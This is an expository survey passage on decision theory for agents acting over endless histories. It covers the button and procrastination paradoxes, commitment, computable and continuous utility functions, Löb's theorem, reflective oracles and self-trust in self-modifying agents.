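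Pollock proposes judging a new plan by whether it improves the agent's master plan, which merges all the plans the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. An agent at the button with no plan would adopt "press on day 2", since 1/2 is better than 0. But switching to "press on day 3" improves the master plan, and so does each further switch to a later day. An agent that looks for an improvement each day never presses, so it also needs a rule for when to stop looking.

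### Binding oneself to a plan

Eve could also commit herself irrevocably at the start, for example to taking the first million pieces and no more. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that rational agents should welcome this ability. They also accept that if Eve cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the same reasoning applies to every other adviser.

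In Wyeth and Hutter's button example, an agent that commits to pressing on day 100 gets a utility of 0.99. Commitment does not help the agent choose a day, because there is no best plan to commit to. But it does keep the agent from delaying when day 100 arrives. An agent that settles for 0.99 without committing would then rather press on day 101.

Without binding, the difficulty is worse than a temptation to delay. Suppose the agent chooses afresh each day, always takes the better option, and correctly foresees what it will do later. On day t it knows that tomorrow it will secure at least 1 − 1/(t + 1), since it could simply press then. That is more than it gets by pressing today, so it waits. The same reasoning applies every day, so the agent never presses and gets 0, which contradicts what it foresaw. No such agent is possible. (In the procrastination paradox, where an agent delays because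 it trusts its later self to act, waiting need not pay any more than acting at once.)

An agent at the button does not need to bind itself perfectly, but Eve does. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point about Eve to Jamie Dreier: if she has even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she will almost certainly take infinitely many. Slips help the agent at the button. If it always means to wait but has a one-in-ten-million chance each day of pressing by accident, it will almost certainly press eventually, and its expected utility is about 0.9999984. A smaller chance of slipping gives a higher expected utility, unless the chance is zero, in which case the expected utility is 0.

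Arntzenius and colleagues use binding to defend standard decision theory. They argue that if a decision rule leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, the rule is not at fault. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) replies that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests that we should reject it. The button example gives him some support. An agent that cannot bind itself but presses on day 100 out of habit gets 0.99, while one that follows the standard rule every day cannot form a consistent prediction of its own behaviour.

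Where a best policy exists, an agent has no reason to abandon it midway. If a different continuation were better from some point the agent has a positive chance of reaching, a policy that included it would have been better from the start. But the agent may still fail to follow the best policy. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Always saying "1" is a best policy, but no single answer affects the prize. If Fred takes his other answers as fixed, he is therefore indifferent every time and may say "0" forever. They advise him to form an intention at the start to say "1" every time, if he can.

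Another of their puzzles shows how discounting restores a best policy. Every evening, a man in Purgatory may accept a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven, which he receives once he stops accepting offers. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad. If all days count equally, stopping after n days in Hell leaves him n days ahead, so accepting one more offer is always better. But if he never stops, he stays in Hell forever, so no policy is best. If each day instead counts 0.99 times as much as the day before, the total value is a continuous function of the history, and the best policy is to accept 20 offers and then stop. This is worth about as much as 9.2 days in Heaven starting at once. When the next offer comes, the relative weights of the remaining days are unchanged, so he refuses it without having committed to do so in advance.

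## Why require a utility function to be computable or continuous?

A best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, but also if it is only upper-semicontinuous, as with the goal "never press". Excluding both that goal and the button goal therefore requires another argument. The main candidates are that an agent cannot use a function it cannot compute, that the axioms of rational preference lead to a computable function, that expected utilities otherwise fail to converge, and that discontinuous goals are not worth studying.

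### Can an agent use a function it cannot compute?

Demski presents the argument from use but rejects it. The argument is that an agent that treats its utility function as a black box and searches for inputs with high values must be able to evaluate the function, and that if the function is a module in a brain, the brain must implement it somehow.

Richter and Wong (2000) defend this argument in *Computable Demand*, adopting the principle that "I can't use a preference relation or utility function that I can't compute". They study consumers for whom all prices, quantities and preferences are computable. If such a consumer's utility function is also quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles of goods is never worse than the worse of the two, a program can compute what the consumer will buy. In *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, they report that many classical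 theorems of economics still hold when preferences must be computable, but that a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply matches demand, is no longer guaranteed to exist.

The principle is plausible for consumers, who can inspect a bundle before they buy it, but an agent can never inspect a complete history. Even if its utility is a discounted sum of rewards, which a program can compute, the agent must choose before most of the rewards arrive. So it chooses by the expected utilities of its policies, and these can be computable even when the utility function is not.

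The earlier policy, which presses with probability 1/4 on the first day, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, has an expected utility of exactly 1/2, even though no program computes the button goal. After T days without a press, the probability of a later press is 1/(T + 2), which is 1/10 after 8 days and 1/100 after 98. If a press is worth 10 and endless waiting −10, as in Demski's version, expected utility starts at 0 and, while no press comes, falls to −8 after 8 days and −9.8 after 98. An observer can update this estimate every day without ever finding out whether a press will come.

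Sometimes the agent does not need even these numbers. For example, if replacing a bulb can only raise the probability that a lamp ever lights, an agent that wants the lamp to light should replace the bulb, whatever that probability is.

The argument from use is partly right. For some computable beliefs, no program can compute the probability that a press ever comes, and critics have raised this against Demski's proposal to assign utilities to events instead of complete histories. How much an agent must be able to compute depends on the range of beliefs it has to handle. Suppose one program computes expected utility for every probability distribution over histories, given approximations to the distribution's probabilities. If a distribution puts all its probability on a single history h, its expected utility is U(h), so the program can compute U itself. Conversely, if U is computable, a table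 of utilities for finite beginnings gives the expected utility for any such distribution. With finitely many actions and percepts, a utility function is therefore computable exactly when one program can compute its expected utility for every distribution.

An agent may not need to handle all possible beliefs. Suppose it knows that, under any policy it would consider, the probability of a first press after day T is at most 1/T. It can then compute its expected utility for the button goal to within 1/T by adding up the probabilities of a first press on each of the first T days. The argument from use shows that an agent must be able to compute, or at least compare, expected utilities, but computability of the utility function follows only if the agent must handle all possible beliefs.

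Another reply is that the agent does not have to evaluate anything. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (2025), contrasts two views of utility functions. On the mentalist view, utilities are real psychological states. On the view he calls behaviourist, an agent has only preferences, and an observer uses a utility function to summarise them. The economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage took the second view when they claimed only that people act as if they calculated expected utilities. On this view, a machine that presses the button on day one and then does nothing has acted optimally for the button goal, although it contains no utility function.

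The argument from use is stronger when the agent must learn its estimates from experience. A chess program can correct its estimates of positions because games end and have results. An agent with a continuous utility function gets similar feedback, because after enough steps the history so far determines the utility of the whole history to within any given error. Under the button goal, the agent gets a final result if it presses the button, but none while it waits.

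### Do the axioms of rational preference imply continuity?

The usual justification for maximising expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem has three axioms:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive.
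- If the agent mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, its preference between them does not change.
- If lottery Q is better than P and worse than R, then some mixture of P and R is worse than Q and some other mixture of P and R is better than Q.

An agent satisfies the axioms if and only if some utility function on outcomes makes it prefer whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. (Lopez-Wild prints the third axiom with "at least as good as" in place of "better than". In that form it fails for every agent that prefers anything to anything else, because mixing P with a better lottery always gives something better than P.)

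The theorem does not establish whether a program can compute the utility function. In *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, Richter and Wong proved a computable version for consumers choosing among bundles of goods. Lopez-Wild's version covers lotteries over a much wider range of outcomes, including the real numbers and the infinite binary sequences. Each of his outcome spaces has a countable list of simple points that come arbitrarily close to every other point, and a program can compute the distances between the simple points. For histories, the simple points could be histories that eventually repeat a fixed entry forever. A simple lottery assigns rational probabilities to finitely many simple points.

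Lopez-Wild calls preferences computable continuous if they meet two conditions. First, for every lottery, the set of better lotteries and the set of worse lotteries are both open, so any lottery close enough to a better one is also better. Second, given any simple lottery, a program can list basic open sets whose union is the set of better lotteries, and do the same for the worse ones. He proves (Theorem 2) that an agent has a computable utility function if its preferences are computable continuous and satisfy the remaining von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

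The construction starts with two simple lotteries R and S, with S better than R, and gives them utilities 0 and 1. A mixture with a 30 per cent chance of S and a 70 per cent chance of R then has utility 0.3. If a history h has utility 0.34, which the program does not know, the program runs the listings for many such mixtures in parallel and eventually finds that h is better than the 30 per cent mixture and worse than the 40 per cent mixture. Finer mixtures give the utility to any desired accuracy, and a similar method works for utilities below 0 or above 1. The program never has to establish that the agent is exactly indifferent between two lotteries, which might take forever.

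Theorem 3 is a partial converse. If the outcome space is computably compact, a computable utility function gives computable continuous preferences. A space is computably compact if, given any listed sequence of basic open regions that covers it, a program can find finitely many of them that already cover it. The space of histories has this property when there are finitely many possible actions and percepts. So for the agents considered so far, requiring a computable utility function is equivalent to requiring computable continuous preferences.

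Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse holds without computable compactness. It fails for unbounded utilities. Suppose the outcomes are whole numbers and the utility of n is n. A lottery that gives n² with probability 1/n, and 0 otherwise, has expected utility n. As n grows, these lotteries approach getting 0 for certain, but their expected utilities grow without limit. The lotteries worse than getting 1 for certain therefore do not form an open set. The converse holds for bounded utilities, because Lopez-Wild's proof uses compactness only to obtain a bound.

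None of this justifies continuity, because Theorem 2 assumes it. The third von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, often called the continuity axiom, does not justify it either. That axiom concerns small changes in the probabilities of fixed outcomes, whereas continuity of a utility function concerns small changes in the outcomes themselves. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) makes the general point that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem depends on mixing lotteries and uses no notion of closeness between outcomes. The theorem therefore implies nothing about whether the utility function is continuous.

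The button goal satisfies all three axioms, because the expected utility of a lottery is the probability that the agent ever presses, and any agent that maximises such an expected utility obeys the axioms. For example, a 30 per cent chance of a press lies between no press and a certain press. A mixture of those two that gives a 20 per cent chance of a press is worse than the 30 per cent chance, and a mixture that gives a 40 per cent chance is better.

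But the preferences are not continuous. However large t is, a guaranteed first press on day t is better than a fair coin toss between pressing on day one and never pressing. As t grows, this guaranteed press comes arbitrarily close to a guarantee of never pressing, which is worse than the coin toss. The set of lotteries worse than the coin toss is therefore not open, so Theorem 2 does not apply.

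Rational agents may not need continuous preferences. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* regards a closely related assumption about preferences as too strong for standard applications. Many of these use unbounded utilities, such as a utility proportional to money, which continuity over all lotteries would exclude. This objection doesn't apply to infinite histories built from finite sets of actions and percepts, because every continuous utility function on them is bounded. But the button goal is bounded too, so boundedness is no reason to require continuity.

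Lopez-Wild studies computable preferences for two reasons. Humans, animals and any algorithms we would call agents are probably computable, and a scientist who wants to predict an agent's choices needs a utility function that can be computed from its preferences. If agents are computable, none of them could correctly answer every question about an uncomputable preference, but an agent could still have such a preference and answer many of the questions correctly. The second reason explains why computable preferences are convenient for the scientist, but it gives the agent no reason to have them.

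A limited set of choices also cannot show which kind of preferences an agent has. Suppose an agent with the button goal chooses among finitely many lotteries, each over finitely many histories. Any first presses in those histories come before some day N. The goal "press by day N" assigns each of these histories the same utility as the button goal does, so it leads to the same choices, but it is computable and the button goal is not. If utilities are only summaries of choices actually made, the dispute over continuity has no consequences for such an agent. It matters for agents that plan over infinitely many possible histories.

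### Do expected utilities converge?

De Blanc offers a different kind of argument, that an agent cannot rank policies whose expected utilities are infinite or undefined. The standard example is the St Petersburg game, in which the player wins 2^k if a fair coin first lands heads on toss k. Its expected payoff is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, as with the wine opened in a random year.

An unbounded payoff can still have a finite expected value. If the player wins only 1.5^k, the expected payoff is 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3. De Blanc shows that slowing the growth of an unbounded payoff in this way does not make expected utility converge for an agent that gives every computable hypothesis nonzero probability.

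De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves a simple version. The agent sends a whole number to its environment and receives one in return, and its utility depends on the number it receives. It has tried finitely many inputs so far. De Blanc assumes that every computable environment consistent with those results has a positive probability, and that a program can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description. The probabilities need not be computable. If the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any untried input is a series that does not converge. If the utility function is bounded, the series always converges.

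His 2009 theorem, described in the first section, extends this result to agents that act repeatedly. Similarly, if a program can find beginnings of histories that guarantee arbitrarily low utility, every policy's expected utility is undefined or −∞. If programs can find beginnings that guarantee arbitrarily high utility and others that guarantee arbitrarily low utility, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

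The proof builds a kind of St Petersburg game out of programs. Suppose, for example, that hypothesis number i has a probability of at least 2^−i. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs, in a fixed list of all programs, prints before it halts. For each program that prints a number m, there is an environment that runs the program and then sends the agent percepts that guarantee a utility of at least m. We can compute this environment's position in the list of hypotheses, so a computable function g(j) bounds the positions of all the environments built from the first j programs.

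One of those environments has probability at least 2^−g(j) and delivers a utility of at least B(j), so it contributes at least B(j) × 2^−g(j) to expected utility. Since 2^g(j) is a computable function of j, and B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, infinitely many of these contributions are greater than 1, so the series cannot converge. In the St Petersburg game, payoffs grow just fast enough to offset their falling probabilities, but here they grow faster than any computable function.

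These environments ignore the agent's actions, so every policy has the same problem. Experience does not help either, because De Blanc chooses environments that fit everything the agent has seen so far, and Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of a hypothesis that predicted the data with certainty.

The argument depends less on computability than it seems to, because with finitely many possible percepts, every computable utility function is bounded and so its expectation converges. The expectation of a computable utility function can fail to converge only if there are infinitely many possible percepts, as when de Blanc allows any whole number as a percept.

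Requiring a utility function to be computable also does not make its expectation converge. De Blanc proves that the expectation never converges for an unbounded computable utility function on his percept sequences. He also gives an unbounded, uncomputable utility function whose expectation is finite: the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's percepts. The hypothesis numbered i needs only about log₂ i bits to describe, so (if the agent's policy is computable) this utility grows far more slowly than the probability falls. To get convergence, he suggests bounded utilities, a smaller set of hypotheses, or utilities that depend on more than percepts.

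The convergence argument therefore supports only boundedness. The button goal always takes a value from 0 to 1, so its expected utility exists for every policy and every probability distribution.

### Are discontinuous goals worth having?

A reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* asks whether we truly need uncomputable utility functions, and distrusts generalisation for its own sake. The reviewer would rather understand the simplest non-trivial case thoroughly before deciding which generalisations are desirable, and thinks theorists do not yet understand the computable case well enough.

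This is sensible advice about the order of research, but a poor reason to conclude that an agent with a discontinuous utility function is irrational. A theory that starts with computable goals may later extend to others.

Discontinuous functions can also seem strange in themselves. In the button goal, an agent that first presses after a billion years gets full utility, while one that behaves identically until then but never presses gets none. A discontinuous function may leave the agent with no best policy, as with the button that gives more utility the longer the agent waits before pressing it.

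But a discontinuous goal can be easy to understand. A curator may want a painting never to burn. If the utility is 1 when it never burns and 0 when it does, this goal is as discontinuous as the button goal, because a painting that survives a million years may still burn the next day. Likewise, computer scientists who require mutual exclusion don't add that late violations matter less.

The more serious complaint also doesn't apply to the curator's goal, "never let the painting burn", because that goal, like "never press", has a best policy in every environment. The objection that a best policy may not exist counts against "wait as long as possible, but not forever", but not against the curator's goal.

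A defender of continuity can reply that the curator does not really mean "never". Perhaps a painting that burns after a million years of exhibition is almost as good as one that lasts forever. The curator's utility function may well then be continuous, with the utility of a fire on day t approaching 1 as t grows. But some people would reject this claim about what the curator values. If the curator insists that a fire at any date is a loss of at least some fixed size, the utility function is discontinuous, and no axiom discussed so far forbids that.

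Much of the strangeness also comes from allowing infinite histories. If the curator knows that the museum will close for good on a certain day, "never burn" becomes a goal with a deadline, and such goals are always computable. The restriction matters only when the agent cannot set such a date in advance, which is also when people are most likely to use words like "never" and "some day".

Demski observes that supporters of computable utilities might welcome excluding the button goal, since doing so also removes the procrastination paradox. Whether that is a gain depends on whether the goal is legitimate. If an agent can sensibly want to press a button on some day, without minding which, then excluding its utility function doesn't solve the problem of how it should act.

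## Can an agent that trusts its successors postpone a task for ever?

The procrastination paradox, which disappears if we exclude the button goal, concerns an agent that decides afresh each day whether to press the button or leave it for tomorrow. A press on any day earns the full utility of 1, so an agent that is sure of a later press loses nothing by waiting. In the paradox, the agent has an apparently good proof of a later press every day, and so it never presses. (*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) uses the same name for a different problem, in which an agent keeps waiting for a larger payoff, as with the button that pays more for waiting.)

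### A proof for every day

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that can either press a button now or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice the next day, with the same program. We can treat each day's agent as a separate one, so that agent 1 acts on day 1, agent 2 on day 2 and so on. Each agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it itself. This rule seems to guarantee that either the current agent or a later one will press the button.

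Agent 1 now looks for a proof, and reasons as follows:

1. If I wait, agent 2 will follow the same rule as I do.
2. So either agent 2 will press, or it will have proved that some agent after it will press.
3. Whatever agent 2 proves is true.
4. In both cases, some agent after me will press.

This is the proof agent 1 needed, so it waits. Agent 2 applies the same argument to agent 3 and waits too. Every agent in the chain has a proof that a later agent will press, so none ever presses.

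The same argument is harmless if the chain has a last agent. With 30 agents, agent 30 has no successor, so it can't prove that a later agent will press the button, and it presses. Agent 29 and all the agents before it are therefore correct when they predict that a later agent will press. In an endless chain, each agent's prediction depends on the next agent's, and no agent ever has to press, so the button can stay unpressed for ever.

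Step 3 is the doubtful one, but an agent that plans ahead needs something like it. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares consider agents that improve themselves until their later versions are far more intelligent. An earlier version can't work out in detail what a more intelligent one will do, so it needs general grounds for trusting the later version's reasoning.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

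A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, chosen so that a program can check whether a text is a proof. Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. We can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can also express statements such as "program 17 halts" or "Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1".

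A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves about the whole numbers is true. Soundness is the stronger property. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove its own consistency, so it remains consistent when we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The enlarged theory is unsound, because it proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, and no number does.

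Step 3 amounts to the claim that agent 2's theory is sound. Suppose first that all the agents use the same theory T, so T has to prove its own soundness. Löb's theorem makes this impossible if T is consistent and includes Peano arithmetic, because T can then prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it also proves φ. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If our theory proved the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

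A theory T that proved "if T proves S, then S" for every statement S would prove it for 0 = 1, and would therefore prove 0 = 1. Even one instance is enough to cause a problem. If T proves "if T proves that some agent presses the button, then some agent presses the button", then T proves that some agent presses the button, and every agent could cite that theorem as a reason to wait.

Fallenstein and Soares also consider agents that use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own soundness, so agent 1 can't carry out step 3, and it presses. They regard this as ZFC's solution to the paradox. But an agent using ZFC also can't justify harmless changes to its own program if the justification depends on trusting the new version's proofs. They call this problem the Löbian obstacle, and warn that a solution to it must not bring the paradox back.

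Another solution is to change what the agent assumes about waiting. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* studies a program that should send a message only if the receiver would not otherwise come to know its content. The program can put off sending for the same reason that the agents put off pressing. The paper calls this the procrastinator paradox. One way to resolve it is to assume that an action not performed now will never be performed. For example, washing the dishes becomes urgent today if the agent assumes that otherwise it will never wash them. Under this assumption agent 1 presses. But the assumption is usually false, and an agent that always made it could never sensibly leave a task for tomorrow.

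### An endless sequence of theories

The agents could instead use different theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms stating that Tₙ is sound. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven such steps the successor uses T₀ and cannot trust any further successor.

An agent with an endless future needs an infinite sequence of theories in which T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, T₂ proves that T₃ is sound, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found such a sequence in 2013. Its theories are consistent but unsound. A theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which Yudkowsky reports in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, shows that the unsoundness is unavoidable. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then the theories all have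 only nonstandard models.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are the standard model of Peano arithmetic. Nonstandard models contain the ordinary numbers plus other elements, each larger than every ordinary number. If a theory has only nonstandard models, at least one of its theorems is false of the ordinary numbers.

We can prove the theorem by expressing the paradox in arithmetic, assuming that a single program can list the axioms of all the theories in the sequence. Let agent n press if and only if Tₙ does not prove "some agent after n presses". This definition is circular, but the standard diagonal lemma supplies an arithmetical statement with this property.

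We reason within Tₙ. If agent n + 1 presses, then some agent after n presses. If agent n + 1 does not press, then by definition Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n + 1 presses. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so some agent after n + 1 does press. Either way, some agent after n presses, so Tₙ proves the statement that makes agent n wait. This holds for every n, so no agent ever presses. Every theory in the sequence proves something false about the natural numbers, so the standard model is not a model of any of them.

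These theories can be consistent and still be false. If an agent waits, a program can confirm this in finitely many steps by checking the proof of a later press that led the agent to wait. So T₁ proves "no press on day 1", "no press on day 2" and so on for every ordinary day, and it also proves that there is a press on some day. These statements don't produce a contradiction, because any finite number of them can be true together.

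In a model of T₁, the press happens on a day whose number is one of the extra elements. *A Comment Thread for NSA-7 and NSA-8* points out that counting down from such an element n, through n − 1, n − 2 and so on, continues for ever without reaching an ordinary number. So the agents' proofs are about a pressing day that no agent will ever reach, and no finite observation can show them that it will not come.

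### Probabilities instead of proofs

Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox returns in almost the same form in a logic that replaces the certainty of proofs with probabilities. This logic, designed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those same probabilities. It describes its own probabilities correctly up to an arbitrarily small error, which lets it avoid the Löbian obstacle.

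The reason is easier to see with reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Given a program and a number p, it reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability above or below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer.

Let vₙ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent n or some later agent presses. Agent n asks the oracle to compare vₙ₊₁ with 1, and presses if the answer is "below". The program for vₙ checks agent n and queries the oracle about vₙ₊₁, because checking each later agent in turn would never end.

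Suppose vₙ were less than 1 for some n. Then vₙ₊₁, which can't be larger than vₙ, would also be less than 1, so the oracle would have to answer "below" and agent n would press. But then vₙ would be 1, a contradiction. So vₙ is 1 for every n. At exactly 1, however, the oracle may give either answer, and it can answer so that every agent waits. If nobody presses, the definitions require only that all the vₙ are equal, which holds when they are all 1. The oracle can therefore consistently report that a press is certain although no agent ever presses.

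The paradox doesn't need self-reference. Suppose an agent predicts its later choices as if a fair coin toss decided each day whether it presses. However many days it has waited, it still assigns probability 1 to pressing later. Pressing and waiting then have the same expected utility, and if the agent always breaks the tie by waiting, it never presses.

Remembering its past choices may not help the agent. Suppose it believes that it presses each day with some fixed but unknown probability, and at first treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n days of waiting, it assigns probability 1/(n + 2) to pressing on the next day. After 1,000 days this is less than a thousandth, yet the agent still assigns probability 1 to pressing on some later day.

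A little doubt would break the tie. If the agent assigns a 1 per cent probability to never pressing if it waits, waiting is worth 0.99 and pressing is worth 1, so it presses at once. But neither step 3 nor the oracle's rules allow such doubt.

### What continuity repairs

We can make the utility function continuous by making a first press on day t worth 0.9^(t−1) instead of 1. Let vₙ be the value of agent n's situation, discounted to day n. It is 1 if agent n presses and 0.9 × vₙ₊₁ if it waits. If nobody ever pressed, v₁ would equal 0.9 × v₂, which equals 0.81 × v₃, and so on. Since no value can exceed 1, v₁ would be at most 0.9^n for every n, and would therefore be 0. The oracle can thus no longer report a press that never happens. Since pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, agent 1 presses.

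This works for every continuous utility function. Under the original button goal, the best and worst possible final utilities remain different however long the agent waits, so it can go on believing for ever that the button will be pressed later. Under a continuous function, the two converge to each other, so any estimate that stays between them converges to the true utility. If each day's estimate is also the correctly weighted average of the possible estimates for the next day, even the first estimate is exactly right. For any ε > 0, there is a horizon H after which the best and worst possible utilities differ by at most ε. The first estimate is the average of the estimates after H days, each of which is within ε of the true utility, so the first estimate is too. Since this holds for every ε, the first estimate has no error.

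An agent with correct estimates can safely decide one day at a time if its utility function is continuous. In that case, its policy is optimal if, after every possible history, it can't raise its expected utility by changing only its current action. If another policy were better by ε, we could follow it for long enough to gain at least ε/2 and then return to the original policy. This combined policy would depart from the original at only finitely many steps. Working backwards from the last of these steps, we could restore the original actions one by one without losing expected utility. The original policy would then be at least as good as the combined one, which is a contradiction. The result can fail for discontinuous goals, such as Fred's goal of saying "1" infinitely often.

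An example shows how this removes the temptation to delay. Suppose a first press on day t is worth 0.99^(t−1), and each day of waiting saves the agent effort worth c, with the same discount. On day 1, pressing is worth 1, while waiting and pressing the next day is worth c + 0.99. Waiting is better only if c is more than 0.01. But then waiting for ever is worth c/(1 − 0.99) = 100c, which is more than 1. So a one-day delay is better than pressing now only when never pressing is also better.

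If an agent's estimates only have to stay between the best and worst possible utilities, they may become accurate too late to be useful. With the discount of 0.99 and no effort saved by waiting, an agent that has waited 459 days can no longer earn as much as 0.01, so its estimate must also be below 0.01. The estimate is accurate by then because the agent has already missed almost everything it could have earned.

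Continuity also helps agents that use proofs, if the utility function is computable. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* constructs an endless sequence of theories that are sound if ZFC is consistent. Each Tₙ adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any given n, Tₙ can prove by calculation that n encodes no such proof, and therefore that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

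Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for goals such as "do not destroy the world". Suppose the world is computable and Tₙ₊₁ proves that it is never destroyed, when in fact it is destroyed on some day. A finite calculation would show this, so Tₙ₊₁ would also prove that the world is destroyed, and would be inconsistent. So if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, any statement of this form that it proves is true. The argument doesn't work for "press on some day", which no finite calculation can refute.

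Fallenstein and Soares apply such a sequence to discounted sums of rewards. An agent considering a change to its program checks whether the new program would earn at least as much as the old one. If it would earn less, finitely many terms are enough to show this, because the remaining rewards eventually become too small to close the gap. The claim that the new program earns at least as much can therefore be refuted by a finite calculation if it is false, just like "the world is never destroyed", and an agent using Tₙ can trust a successor that proves it in Tₙ₊₁. The same reasoning covers any computable utility function, provided that the environment and the policies are also computable. The agent can then justify an endless series of changes to its program while all of its theories remain sound.

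### What continuity leaves unsolved

Löb's theorem applies to every statement, including those that a finite calculation can settle. An agent whose only goal is to press the button by day 30 has a computable utility function, but its theory still can't prove "if φ is provable, then φ" unless it already proves φ. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't necessarily help, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* establishes a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

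Fallenstein's agents avoid this problem by moving to a new theory at each step, but we have to assume that ZFC is consistent. A theory's proof of its own consistency would give us no reason to believe that the theory is consistent. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

Others have changed the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes agents that reason with a notion of assertibility, in systems that prove that whatever they prove is assertible. But if we start from Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which is a consistent theory, the resulting system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so a proof of assertibility is only as reliable as the theory the agent starts from.

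*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks for axioms about belief from which Löb's theorem doesn't follow. If the theorem holds for an agent's beliefs, and the agent believes that it never believes a contradiction, then it believes a contradiction. The paper rejects dropping the requirement that beliefs be consistent, because the logic would then only describe how agents with contradictory beliefs think, and not set a standard for correct reasoning.

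In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when it has the chance. They assume that utility depends only on how an agent behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself, because some policy without modifications produces the same behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust.

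A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that it chooses red the other time is more than two-thirds, red is the better choice now. To prove that such an agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never faces such situations. They admit that its trust then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

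They then replace part of this assumption with a narrower one, Faith in Joint Argmax. Roughly, the agent expects that leaving a later choice to its later self is at least as good as fixing that choice now. An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows some error in this expectation and shows that the error carries over to the final result without growing. For the agent to stop wanting to modify itself, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the note does not show that it does.

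Even perfect trust of this kind does not guarantee that the agent will press the button. The agent that predicts its later choices as if they were coin tosses expects a utility of 1 whether it fixes tomorrow's choice today or leaves it open. It therefore satisfies the assumption and does not want to modify itself, but if it breaks ties by waiting, it never presses the button.

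## Does continuity make an agent neglect the far future?

If an agent's utility function is continuous, then for every ε > 0 there is a time H after which nothing that happens can change its utility by more than ε. Suppose one extra good today raises the agent's utility by 0.01. Then after some date, no event can change its utility by as much as that good does, not even the permanent loss of everything it values.

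The economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls a ranking of endless streams of goods a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever a stream x is better than a stream y, there is a date after which no change to either stream can reverse their ranking. Every continuous utility function over histories has this property. If U(x) exceeds U(y) by d, the horizon for ε = d/3 is such a date, because later changes move each utility by at most d/3 and so x stays ahead. *Future-blindness and the product topology* (2026) shows that the product topology, in which streams are close if they nearly agree over a long beginning, is the finest one that guarantees "eventual blindness" to the future.

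Continuity makes an agent neglect the far future only relative to nearer stakes. If two policies lead to the same first H steps, an agent that gives every step some weight still chooses the one with the better future after that, however small the difference in utility.

### Swapping two dates

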